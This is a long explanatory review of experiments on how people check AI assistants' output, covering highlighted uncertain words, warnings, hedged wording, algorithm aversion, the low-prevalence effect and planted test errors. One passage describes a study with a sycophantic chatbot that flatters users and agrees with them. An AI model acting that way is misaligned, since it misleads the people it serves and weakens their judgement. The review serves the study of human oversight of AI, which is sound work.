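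Marking words in red seems to have made people more willing to accept answers, while hardly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, if rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 without marks and 1.0 with them, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.5 to 0.7.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when only a few words in an answer are red, people may be reassured that the rest has been checked. Some participants called the marks an "attention guide", while others found them distracting. The increase in agreement was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it is safer to conclude that these marks failed to help than that they reliably do harm. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting didn't improve appropriate reliance either.

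The marks on reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI, but they did not agree with it more often, and they were less confident in their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think these people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources, because they could weigh the arguments and uncertainty scores on the page.

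People checked less, but their accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is that checking didn't help much. The questions were hard to settle with a search, and one participant who reported verifying carefully and being very confident still got only half of them right. Another is that the diagram helped people decide when to check. With it, they searched the web on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 16% of those where it was right, while the group without marks searched at rates that did not differ significantly between the two.

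None of the three designs made a reliable difference to accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The agreement figures have margins of error of about 5 points, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy. It also can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour, because the scores for words came from token probabilities, those for steps and whole answers came from the model's own statements, and each group saw a different kind of display. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail tends to come with its own methods, but a designer can't tell which part to copy. The researchers also didn't select answers where the marks were accurate, which is realistic too but may be the main reason the marks didn't help.

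### How many errors the marks must cover

A simple calculation shows how the same kind of highlighting can help in one product and harm in another. Let r be the share of errors that the interface marks. Readers catch a share h_m of the marked errors and a share h_u of the unmarked ones. Without any marking, they would catch a share h_0 of all errors. With marking, the overall detection rate is

r × h_m + (1 − r) × h_u

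Marking helps if this is greater than h_0. Rearranging gives

r > (h_0 − h_u) / (h_m − h_u)

as long as people catch marked errors more often than unmarked ones. The top of the fraction is what readers lose on an error that the interface leaves unmarked. The bottom is the difference that a mark makes once the interface has highlighting.

With invented figures, suppose readers catch 90% of marked errors, 15% of unmarked errors and 40% of errors when there are no marks at all. The threshold is (0.40 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or one third. If the documents contain 100 errors, the results look like this:

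| Errors marked | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, with no highlighting in use | – | – | 40 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 33 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 45 | 7 or 8 | 52 or 53 |
| 80 | 72 | 3 | 75 |

When an interface marks 20 of the 100 errors, readers catch nearly all of those 20 but ten fewer errors overall than they would with plain text. The interface still looks useful, and users would have trouble noticing the drop, because they see the errors that the marks helped them find but not the ones they missed.

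The threshold depends on the reader as well as the software. Someone who would catch 70% of errors unaided needs an interface that marks at least 73% of them, if the other two rates stay the same. The same highlighting could help a new analyst and hinder an experienced one. Marking correct passages can also raise the threshold, because people stop checking marks that keep turning out to be false. If the detection rate for marked errors fell from 90% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 33% to 71%. One of the programmers who worked with improbable tokens highlighted said there were so many that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

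The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues provides numbers for the formula. The students caught 51% of the errors without alerts, 92% with correct alerts and 22% with misplaced ones, so the threshold is (0.51 − 0.22) / (0.92 − 0.22), or about 41%. If the software had flagged fewer than 41% of the serious errors and a harmless drug the rest of the time, these students would have caught fewer errors with it than without it.

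The formula treats all errors as equally important and ignores the time people spend on false alarms. It also needs detection rates from the system in question. A low detection rate for unmarked errors doesn't prove neglect, because those errors may be harder to spot. This would be likely with an edit model, because it learns from the mistakes people notice. To measure neglect, an experiment has to compare how often people catch the same unmarked errors with and without marks elsewhere in the text.

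### Why people overlook unmarked errors

Researchers in radiology have studied this problem since before AI writing existed. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a scan that may contain a tumour, and the radiologist decides what is there. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) reviews several experiments with such marks. In one, people missed twice as many targets when the software marked the wrong place as when it marked nothing. In another, eye tracking confirmed that marks narrowed the area people searched. Marks from highly accurate software improved performance, as one would expect from the threshold.

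A mark probably makes people search the marked area first and other areas less thoroughly, as *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* proposes. The mark may also affect how they judge what they find. In one of the experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place, although the same laboratory hasn't found this every time.

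Misplaced marks can mislead people even when the software has correctly detected a fault. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected pieces of chocolate with the help of an AI that could highlight the reason for its decision. The highlights had a downside only when they were in the wrong place. People who found nothing at the highlighted spot were apparently inclined to accept a faulty chocolate. The researchers suggest that this may have been a rational way to avoid the effort of checking everything.

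Whether it makes sense to relax when reading unmarked text depends on how many of the errors are marked. In the report with 100 statements and 10 errors, if an interface marks 9 of the errors and 9 correct statements, only 1 of the 82 unmarked statements is wrong, and skimming them is reasonable. If it marks 3 errors and 3 correct statements, 7 of the 94 unmarked statements are wrong. That is 7.4%, not much lower than the original 10%. Skimming the unmarked text is a mistake in the second case, but a manager can't tell from the page which case it is.

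Most of this evidence is about marks in the wrong place, which is slightly different from software failing to mark an error. In a long document the two usually occur together, because something else on the page will be marked. But the manager will probably read every sentence of a report at least once, whereas a radiologist may never look directly at part of a mammogram. People could therefore neglect unmarked errors less in text than in images, but none of the four experiments with AI assistants measured this neglect properly.

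Designers have tried to keep people's attention on the rest of the page. One option is to tell people how fallible the marks are. *The message matters* describes earlier work in which people searched mammograms more fully when they believed the software was less accurate. Another option is soft highlighting, which varies the strength of the marks so that slightly suspicious areas still get some attention. The medical experiment already showed words in lighter and darker shades of red, but people caught no more errors. Shading can't help much if the scores behind it mostly reflect the choice of wording.

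Making the AI's marked errors more obvious seems a surer way to help people catch them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found in a small exploratory study that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake easier to see. For the growth rate in the quarterly report, this might mean showing 14.2% next to the spreadsheet's 4.2%, which gives the manager much more information than a red figure does. It wouldn't help the manager catch an error that the software hadn't found.

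Designers could also let people read the text first and then turn on the marks. This should keep the marks from weakening their search of the unmarked parts, but people may not bother to turn them on. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who could choose when to see the marks used them on only 34% of trials, and the option helped little.

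## Do warnings and hedged wording make people check better?

People are sometimes better at rejecting wrong answers when warned that an assistant may be wrong, but sometimes the warning has no effect. Warnings seem to work best when people can judge the answer themselves or look it up. There is little evidence that the familiar notice under a chat window helps.

Unlike a highlight, a general warning doesn't point the manager to the growth rate, so it can help only by getting them to reread the draft or open the spreadsheet.

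### The notice under the chat window

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, the screen showed an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the other. A randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently.

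Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The notice also had little room to reduce students' reliance on the advice, because they moved only about half as far towards it as people in earlier advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that one more caution made no difference.

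The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to catch. The notice didn't noticeably change how often they followed ChatGPT, but the trial doesn't show whether it would help anyone spot a mistake. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the notice may have prompted a little more thought.

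More explicit labels can change what people think of a chatbot without much reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw a banner above the conversation. A banner disclosing only that they were talking to an AI changed none of their ratings. A banner that disclosed the sycophancy, and another that also described its impact, slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's objectivity and quality, but the labels did little to make people less susceptible to its advice.

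People who doubted this chatbot had no obvious way to check it, since nobody keeps a spreadsheet of who was right in a quarrel.

### A disclaimer on logic questions

The best result for a disclaimer comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment, which used law-school logic questions and questions about jars of beans. Participants answered two of each, before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice, and earned a small bonus for good answers at either stage. The researchers gave good and bad advice equally often and analysed the cases where it contradicted the person's first answer, to tell whether switching was a good decision.

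One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group got an "implicit answer", which argued for an option without naming it or left out the final step of the bean calculation.

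The table gives the results for the logic questions. The d′ and c columns are calculated from the published rates, where rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice counts as a false alarm.

| Advice shown | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| With highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
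| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Highlighting mostly made people more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. The disclaimer seems to have made them better at telling the two apart, since they rejected more of the wrong advice and, if anything, slightly less of the right advice.

The disclaimer did not do the same for the beans. If we count advice as rejected when people moved no more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer raised the rejection of bad advice from 39% to 47%, but also the rejection of good advice from 20% to 26%. d′ stayed at about 0.6 while c fell from 0.6 to 0.4, so people became more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The implicit answer did worse, with people rejecting 55% of both good and bad advice, which gives a d′ of zero. Some people may not have thought the missing sum was worth doing.

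One possible explanation is that a logic question contains everything needed to settle it, so readers can check the answer when reminded to. In a photograph of a jar of beans, many of the beans are hidden, so readers can check much less. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice. Neither explanation fits the timing data perfectly, because people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't.

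The result is also fragile because the improvement has a p-value of .04 and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing across the 36 comparisons in the same table. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers to the logic questions.

Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions. The ratio can rise just because people accept less advice overall, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ stays the same). People with the disclaimer followed slightly more of the good advice, so that can't explain the increase here. It could explain a similar result for another design, which is a reason to look at both rates before believing such a claim.

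Highlighting also led people to rate ChatGPT's advice as less accurate and less helpful, and to say it made them less confident. Yet on the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

### A warning before the task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got more encouraging results from a simpler task. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. A label above each of the 60 samples gave an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for ten samples with a 40/60 split between the colours and right for the rest. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

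In the first experiment, 175 students each read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, while the comparison groups read only that such systems can help reduce human error.

The table compares the ten samples on which the AI was wrong with ten equally balanced samples on which it was right.

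| Experiment | Followed wrong advice, unwarned | Followed wrong advice, warned | Rejected right advice, unwarned | Rejected right advice, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ("20% wrong") | 29% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 (general warning) | 30% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 (general warning) | 35% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, people who read a warning followed wrong advice far less often and rejected right advice hardly more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′ calculated from these rates, was about 0.4 higher in both experiments.

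The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but it barely helped while the AI was giving advice. A group working without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples, so most people who followed the AI's wrong recommendations could have recognised the errors. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was 32% without a warning and 24% with one, which is probably a fairer estimate than either experiment alone.

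After the AI was switched off, the warned group still repeated its mistake in 15% of their answers on these samples, compared with 24% in the unwarned group and 6% among people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than those who had never used it. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

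The evidence that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy is also weak. Students who read "80% correct" followed 20% of the wrong advice, compared with 13% for those who read "20% wrong", but the difference wasn't significant. Even the advantage of "20% wrong" over no information was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

Knowing roughly how often the AI failed didn't protect people either. The students who read nothing about accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet they followed more of its wrong advice than the other groups did. Researchers would also have learned little about the warning from a trust questionnaire, because warned and unwarned participants in the third experiment rated their trust in medical AI almost the same, at 6.2 and 6.3 out of 9.

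### An instruction to stay sceptical

Telling people to be sceptical did not help in four experiments at Paderborn University with 131 people in total (Peters and Scharlau, 2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*). In two experiments, people sorted coloured shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether images were photographs or AI-generated fakes. Everyone classified 216 images alone and then, in a later session, did so again with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end of that session, but in the middle its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%.

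Both groups read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. One group also read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the classifications.

The researchers analysed the results with signal detection theory. Their d′ measures how well a person tells a real image from a fake, or one type of shape from the other, which is slightly different from what d′ has measured so far. They estimated it for each person with and without advice, and the difference shows how much the advice helped.

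They then calculated this difference separately for right and wrong advice. Someone who always follows the advice will have a higher d′ when it is right and a lower one when it is wrong. Someone who knows when to follow it will improve with right advice and lose nothing with wrong advice. They used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. This is useful because people saw much less wrong advice than right advice, which makes the estimates for wrong advice less certain.

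Overall, advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical and by 0.89 in the other group. Correct advice raised it by about 1.4 with the sceptical instruction and 1.5 without it, a small but fairly clear loss. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 with the instruction and 0.68 without it, a difference too small to show whether the instruction protected people from bad advice.

Peters and Scharlau say in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they describe no change, with a small tendency towards harm. The second description fits the numbers better. In one of the four experiments, performance was better with the instruction.

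The raw rates suggest that the instruction barely changed anything. People rejected 56% of wrong advice with it and 54% without it, and they rejected 15% of right advice with it and 14% without it. If we again count rejecting wrong advice as a hit, d′ is about 1.2 in both groups and c is nearly the same, so the sceptical group was no better at telling wrong advice from right and hardly any readier to object.

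This may be because the other group had also read that the AI might make errors. The experiment therefore compared a mild warning with a stronger one, whereas Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants read nothing about AI errors.

### When the assistant hedges

A hedge is a phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but", that an assistant uses to express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers based these answers on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources or search the web.

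One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
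| Confidence in the AI's answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges were significantly more accurate than people who saw none. Rejecting hedged answers out of suspicion alone would not have improved their accuracy, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

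The gain seems to have come mainly from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Because half of the AI's answers were right, we can estimate from the published averages that people accepted about 67% of the wrong answers when the AI didn't hedge and 52% when it hedged in the first person. They accepted about 95% or more of the right answers in both cases. These estimates are rough because the averages come from a statistical model. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain to less reliance on wrong answers.

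The likely explanation is that hedges prompted people to look things up. In the first-person group, people reported relying partly on their own web search for 34% of questions when the AI's answer was hedged and 23% when it wasn't. People without any AI used a web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Hedging therefore seems to have restored a little of the searching that the AI had displaced. Even so, people with no AI were at least as accurate and took less time, so the AI wasn't worth using in this experiment, where its error rate was deliberately high.

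The evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear" is weaker. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects on agreement and accuracy, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. People did want to use the system more when the hedges were impersonal, so a company that cares about repeat customers may prefer them, even though there is less evidence that they improve accuracy.

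How confidently an answer is worded can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Doubtful phrases mostly scored below 10%, and hardly any phrases fell between them and the confident ones. "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention confidence, scored 68%, the same as "I'm fairly sure it's". The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between doubtful and confident phrases is far too large to be noise.

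Hedges had a much smaller effect in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with about 73% of the answers with a first-person hedge. The hedge introduced a full answer with linked sources, which may have reassured readers. Some people probably also looked the question up and found that the AI was right.

If people react this strongly to a doubtful phrase, the assistant needs to use it when it is likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models express both confidence and doubt, but that these expressions are poorly calibrated to how often the models are right. An assistant that is confident in the wrong growth rate will not hedge, and if it hedges on correct figures, the manager may spend the afternoon checking those.

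Researchers need to know how people read a phrase that expresses confidence or doubt before they can tell whether a model uses it well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a dataset in which a language model wrote the same answer in 50 ways, from high confidence to complete uncertainty, and people annotated the wording. The study uses the dataset to compare how different models express confidence.

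### Why similar warnings have different effects

The reader's ability to check the answer explains more of these results than any other factor. The clearest gains came when people could count cells by eye, reread a logic question or search the web. People did much worse at the Paderborn tasks when working alone, so even if they took the instruction seriously, they often couldn't tell whether the AI was wrong. But ability to check can't explain everything, because the same warning worked in Vicente and Matute's second experiment and had little effect in their third.

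Most of the experiments also didn't record whether people checked. Blanchard and colleagues classify both Bo's experiment and the trial of the ChatGPT notice as studies of reliance, not verification. So where a warning had no effect, we can't tell whether people ignored it or checked the answer but learned nothing from it.

The timing of a warning seems to matter less than one might expect. Vicente and Matute's participants saw their warning once, before they started, and it worked in two of three experiments. The banner about sycophancy stayed up for the whole conversation and did little to change the chatbot's influence. Peters and Scharlau, though, suggest that a disclaimer may work better if it stays on screen throughout than if people see it only beforehand.

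More specific wording could help, although the evidence is thin. The "20% wrong" wording and the general warning about bias had similar effects in separate experiments, so an exact figure doesn't seem essential. Attaching a hedge to a particular answer may matter more. Kim's participants searched more often when an answer was hedged, and a notice under every answer couldn't have directed their checking in this way.

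None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people see the same warning every day. Bo and colleagues' participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, and the researchers warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that AI systems often attach the same disclaimer to many different kinds of response. The manager may have read the same notice under hundreds of accurate drafts before the assistant gets a growth rate wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are particularly likely, or varying how they appear in the conversation.

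## Do people check differently after seeing many errors, or few?

People become less willing to use an AI tool after seeing it make more errors, but there is little evidence that they then check its work better. In searches for weapons and tumours, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the same may be true when they check for AI errors. For example, a manager who has read hundreds of accurate drafts may be more likely to miss a wrong growth rate in the next one.

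### What people will pay for a tool that fails

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. Each participant watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a line, or on the most complex ones.

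Participants could then try the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Before each attempt, they stated the most they would pay for it, and the computer drew a random price. They used the tool, and paid that price, only if their bid was at least as high as the price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Both drops were statistically significant. If the tool kept failing at the rate people had just seen, an attempt would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, so bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People undervalued the most reliable tool the most. This comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

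It hardly mattered which diagrams the tool got wrong. Bids for it averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted, in a preregistered plan, that errors on easy diagrams would put people off more. Earlier studies had found that people judge a system as less accurate when it fails at something easy. A tool that fails at three boxes in a line but manages a complicated chart also seems hard to predict, which should make a cautious person pay less for it.

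Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. People may not mind a tool with odd weaknesses if they can learn what those weaknesses are. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, so the pattern of errors may have affected their opinions without affecting what they would pay.

Nobody in this experiment had to find a mistake. A lower bid means someone would use the tool less often, but doesn't show whether they would notice a misplaced arrow when they did. Evidence that early experience changes how people treat later output is also mixed. In *Bias in the Loop*, the AI's early accuracy made no meaningful difference.

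### Dropping an algorithm that does better than you

Bidding less for a worse tool is sensible, but people may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it makes smaller errors than the human alternative. This habit is called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated it in five studies. Participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, or ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

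The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90% to 97% more for the airline passengers. But in the four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Watching a person make forecasts did not make people significantly less likely to choose the person, although the person's mistakes were larger.

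Some participants saw both sets of forecasts in a practice round before choosing, and the model did better for 83% of them. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was significant in three of the four studies that allow the comparison, but not in the fourth (p = 0.11).

Later work limits how far this applies to AI assistants. In the 2015 studies, people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. The manager can rewrite any sentence of a draft, so one bad figure may not be enough to make them give up the assistant. Anthis and colleagues also cite cases of "algorithm appreciation", where people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Their own experiment had no human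 tool-user for comparison, so it can't show whether people punish AI more harshly than they punish humans.

People can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, because deciding whether to keep using a tool is different from deciding how closely to check it. Someone can be quick to drop a tool after seeing it fail, yet check it too little while they still use it. Skitka's participants, for example, underrated their aid but still relied on it too much.

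### Why people miss rare things

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the clinic missed 30% of these cancers, while six radiologists who later read all 100 mammograms in one session missed 12%. The radiologists presumably knew that the later session was a study, which may also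 have made them more careful.

People seem to miss a kind of target more often when that kind is rare, even if other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a manager who corrects clumsy sentences in every draft could still be bad at finding wrong numbers if the assistant almost never gets a number wrong.

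The two main explanations are that people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and that they stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that both happen. In the quarterly report, a reader with a stricter criterion would see 14.2%, feel a slight doubt and let it pass, while one who stopped looking sooner would skim the page it was on.

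The evidence supports a stricter criterion better than a change in sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, with a criterion (c) stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, d′) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

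Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to how much evidence people need before they respond. But people often answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare, so stopping early probably contributes in some tasks.

In many of these experiments, participants learned after every picture whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the shift larger. People who keep hearing that there was nothing to find learn to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more borderline cases as the rare kind. Managers seldom learn straight away that they have missed an error, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their checking would suffer.

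### Tests closer to AI output

There is little direct evidence on AI drafts. A direct test would need to vary how often an assistant errs, keep the errors equally hard to spot, and measure the share that people catch. Two papers from 2026 come close to this design.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label examples of rare events for AI systems. As the events became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one condition, where 10% of the items were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positives. Combining several people's judgements did not help, because a majority vote does not reduce misses when each person misses more than half. For example, if three people each independently miss 55% of the errors, their majority verdict misses about 57%. A company that adds reviewers would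 do better to investigate anything that even one of them flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

The other paper, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), did use AI drafts, but the reviewer was also an AI. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked briefs about three companies' quarterly results and could look up individual lines of the companies' statements. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, although not in the way their theory predicted. People might do the same if someone gave them an accurate figure, but they usually have to guess the rate from the errors they notice, so a reviewer who misses most errors will guess too low.

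### The share caught and the number let through

Even if people review less reliably when errors are rare, a more accurate assistant may still be safer. Suppose an assistant's errors fall from 10 to 2 per 100 outputs, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. The reviewer would then miss 1.4 errors per 100 outputs (2 × 0.70), down from 4 (10 × 0.40).

| Invented case, per 100 outputs | Errors present | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors let through |
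| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old assistant | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Better assistant, less reliable reviewer | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Better assistant, nobody checks | 2 | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Error rate returns to 10, reviewer unchanged | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The share of errors caught measures the reviewer's performance, while the number that get through also depends on how many the assistant makes. The company's customers or board experience only the errors that get through. A company that counts only complaints would conclude that its review process had improved, even though the reviewer now catches half as large a share of errors as before.

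In this example, fewer errors get through with the better assistant even if the reviewer stops checking, because it makes only 2 errors and the old arrangement let 4 through. With a smaller improvement, from 10 errors to 5, the reviewer would have to catch at least 20% of them to keep the number that get through from rising above 4.

The lower detection rate matters most when the error rate rises again. If an update or an unfamiliar kind of report brings it back to 10 per 100 outputs, a reviewer used to good drafts misses 7 errors instead of 4, at least until their habits adjust. Higher volume can also cancel the gain from a better assistant. At 1.4 missed errors per 100 outputs, a company that uses the assistant for 300 outputs instead of 100 misses 4.2 errors, slightly more than the 4 it missed before.

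The detection rate can fall even if reviewers are as careful as before. As an assistant improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first, leaving errors that the same reviewers would always have found difficult. To distinguish this from a drop in care, researchers have to give reviewers errors of known difficulty.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports already do something like this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was fake. US aviation officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports also use it to measure how well screeners detect threats.

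Laboratory tests suggest that the officials' hope was partly justified. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters. In the last, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. The gain did not require telling students about the targets they had missed, although those who got this feedback did better overall. The planted targets probably worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

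The benefit was modest. The 150 ordinary displays contained 30 real targets, so planting 50 targets helped people find fewer than two more of the real ones.

The gain also depended on which target was planted. In an earlier experiment, when the planted targets were all Ts or all Os, planting didn't help students find the other letter. Eye tracking in another experiment suggests a possible reason. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but they didn't inspect more shapes overall. Planting wrong growth rates in drafts might therefore help the manager find other wrong growth rates, but not an invented quotation or a missing caveat.

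Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to flag things. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that didn't, but the system's performance data are classified.

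*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) suggests another method, which is to give people false feedback, such as telling them they missed a target when there was none. An employer probably couldn't do this for long before staff stopped believing the feedback.

For AI drafts, the software would also have to remove every planted error that the reviewer missed. Suppose the company with 2 real errors per 100 outputs plants 8 more, and detection returns to 60%. The reviewer then misses 0.8 real errors instead of 1.4, but also misses 3.2 planted ones. If the planted errors stayed in, 4 errors per 100 outputs would get through, the same as with the old assistant.

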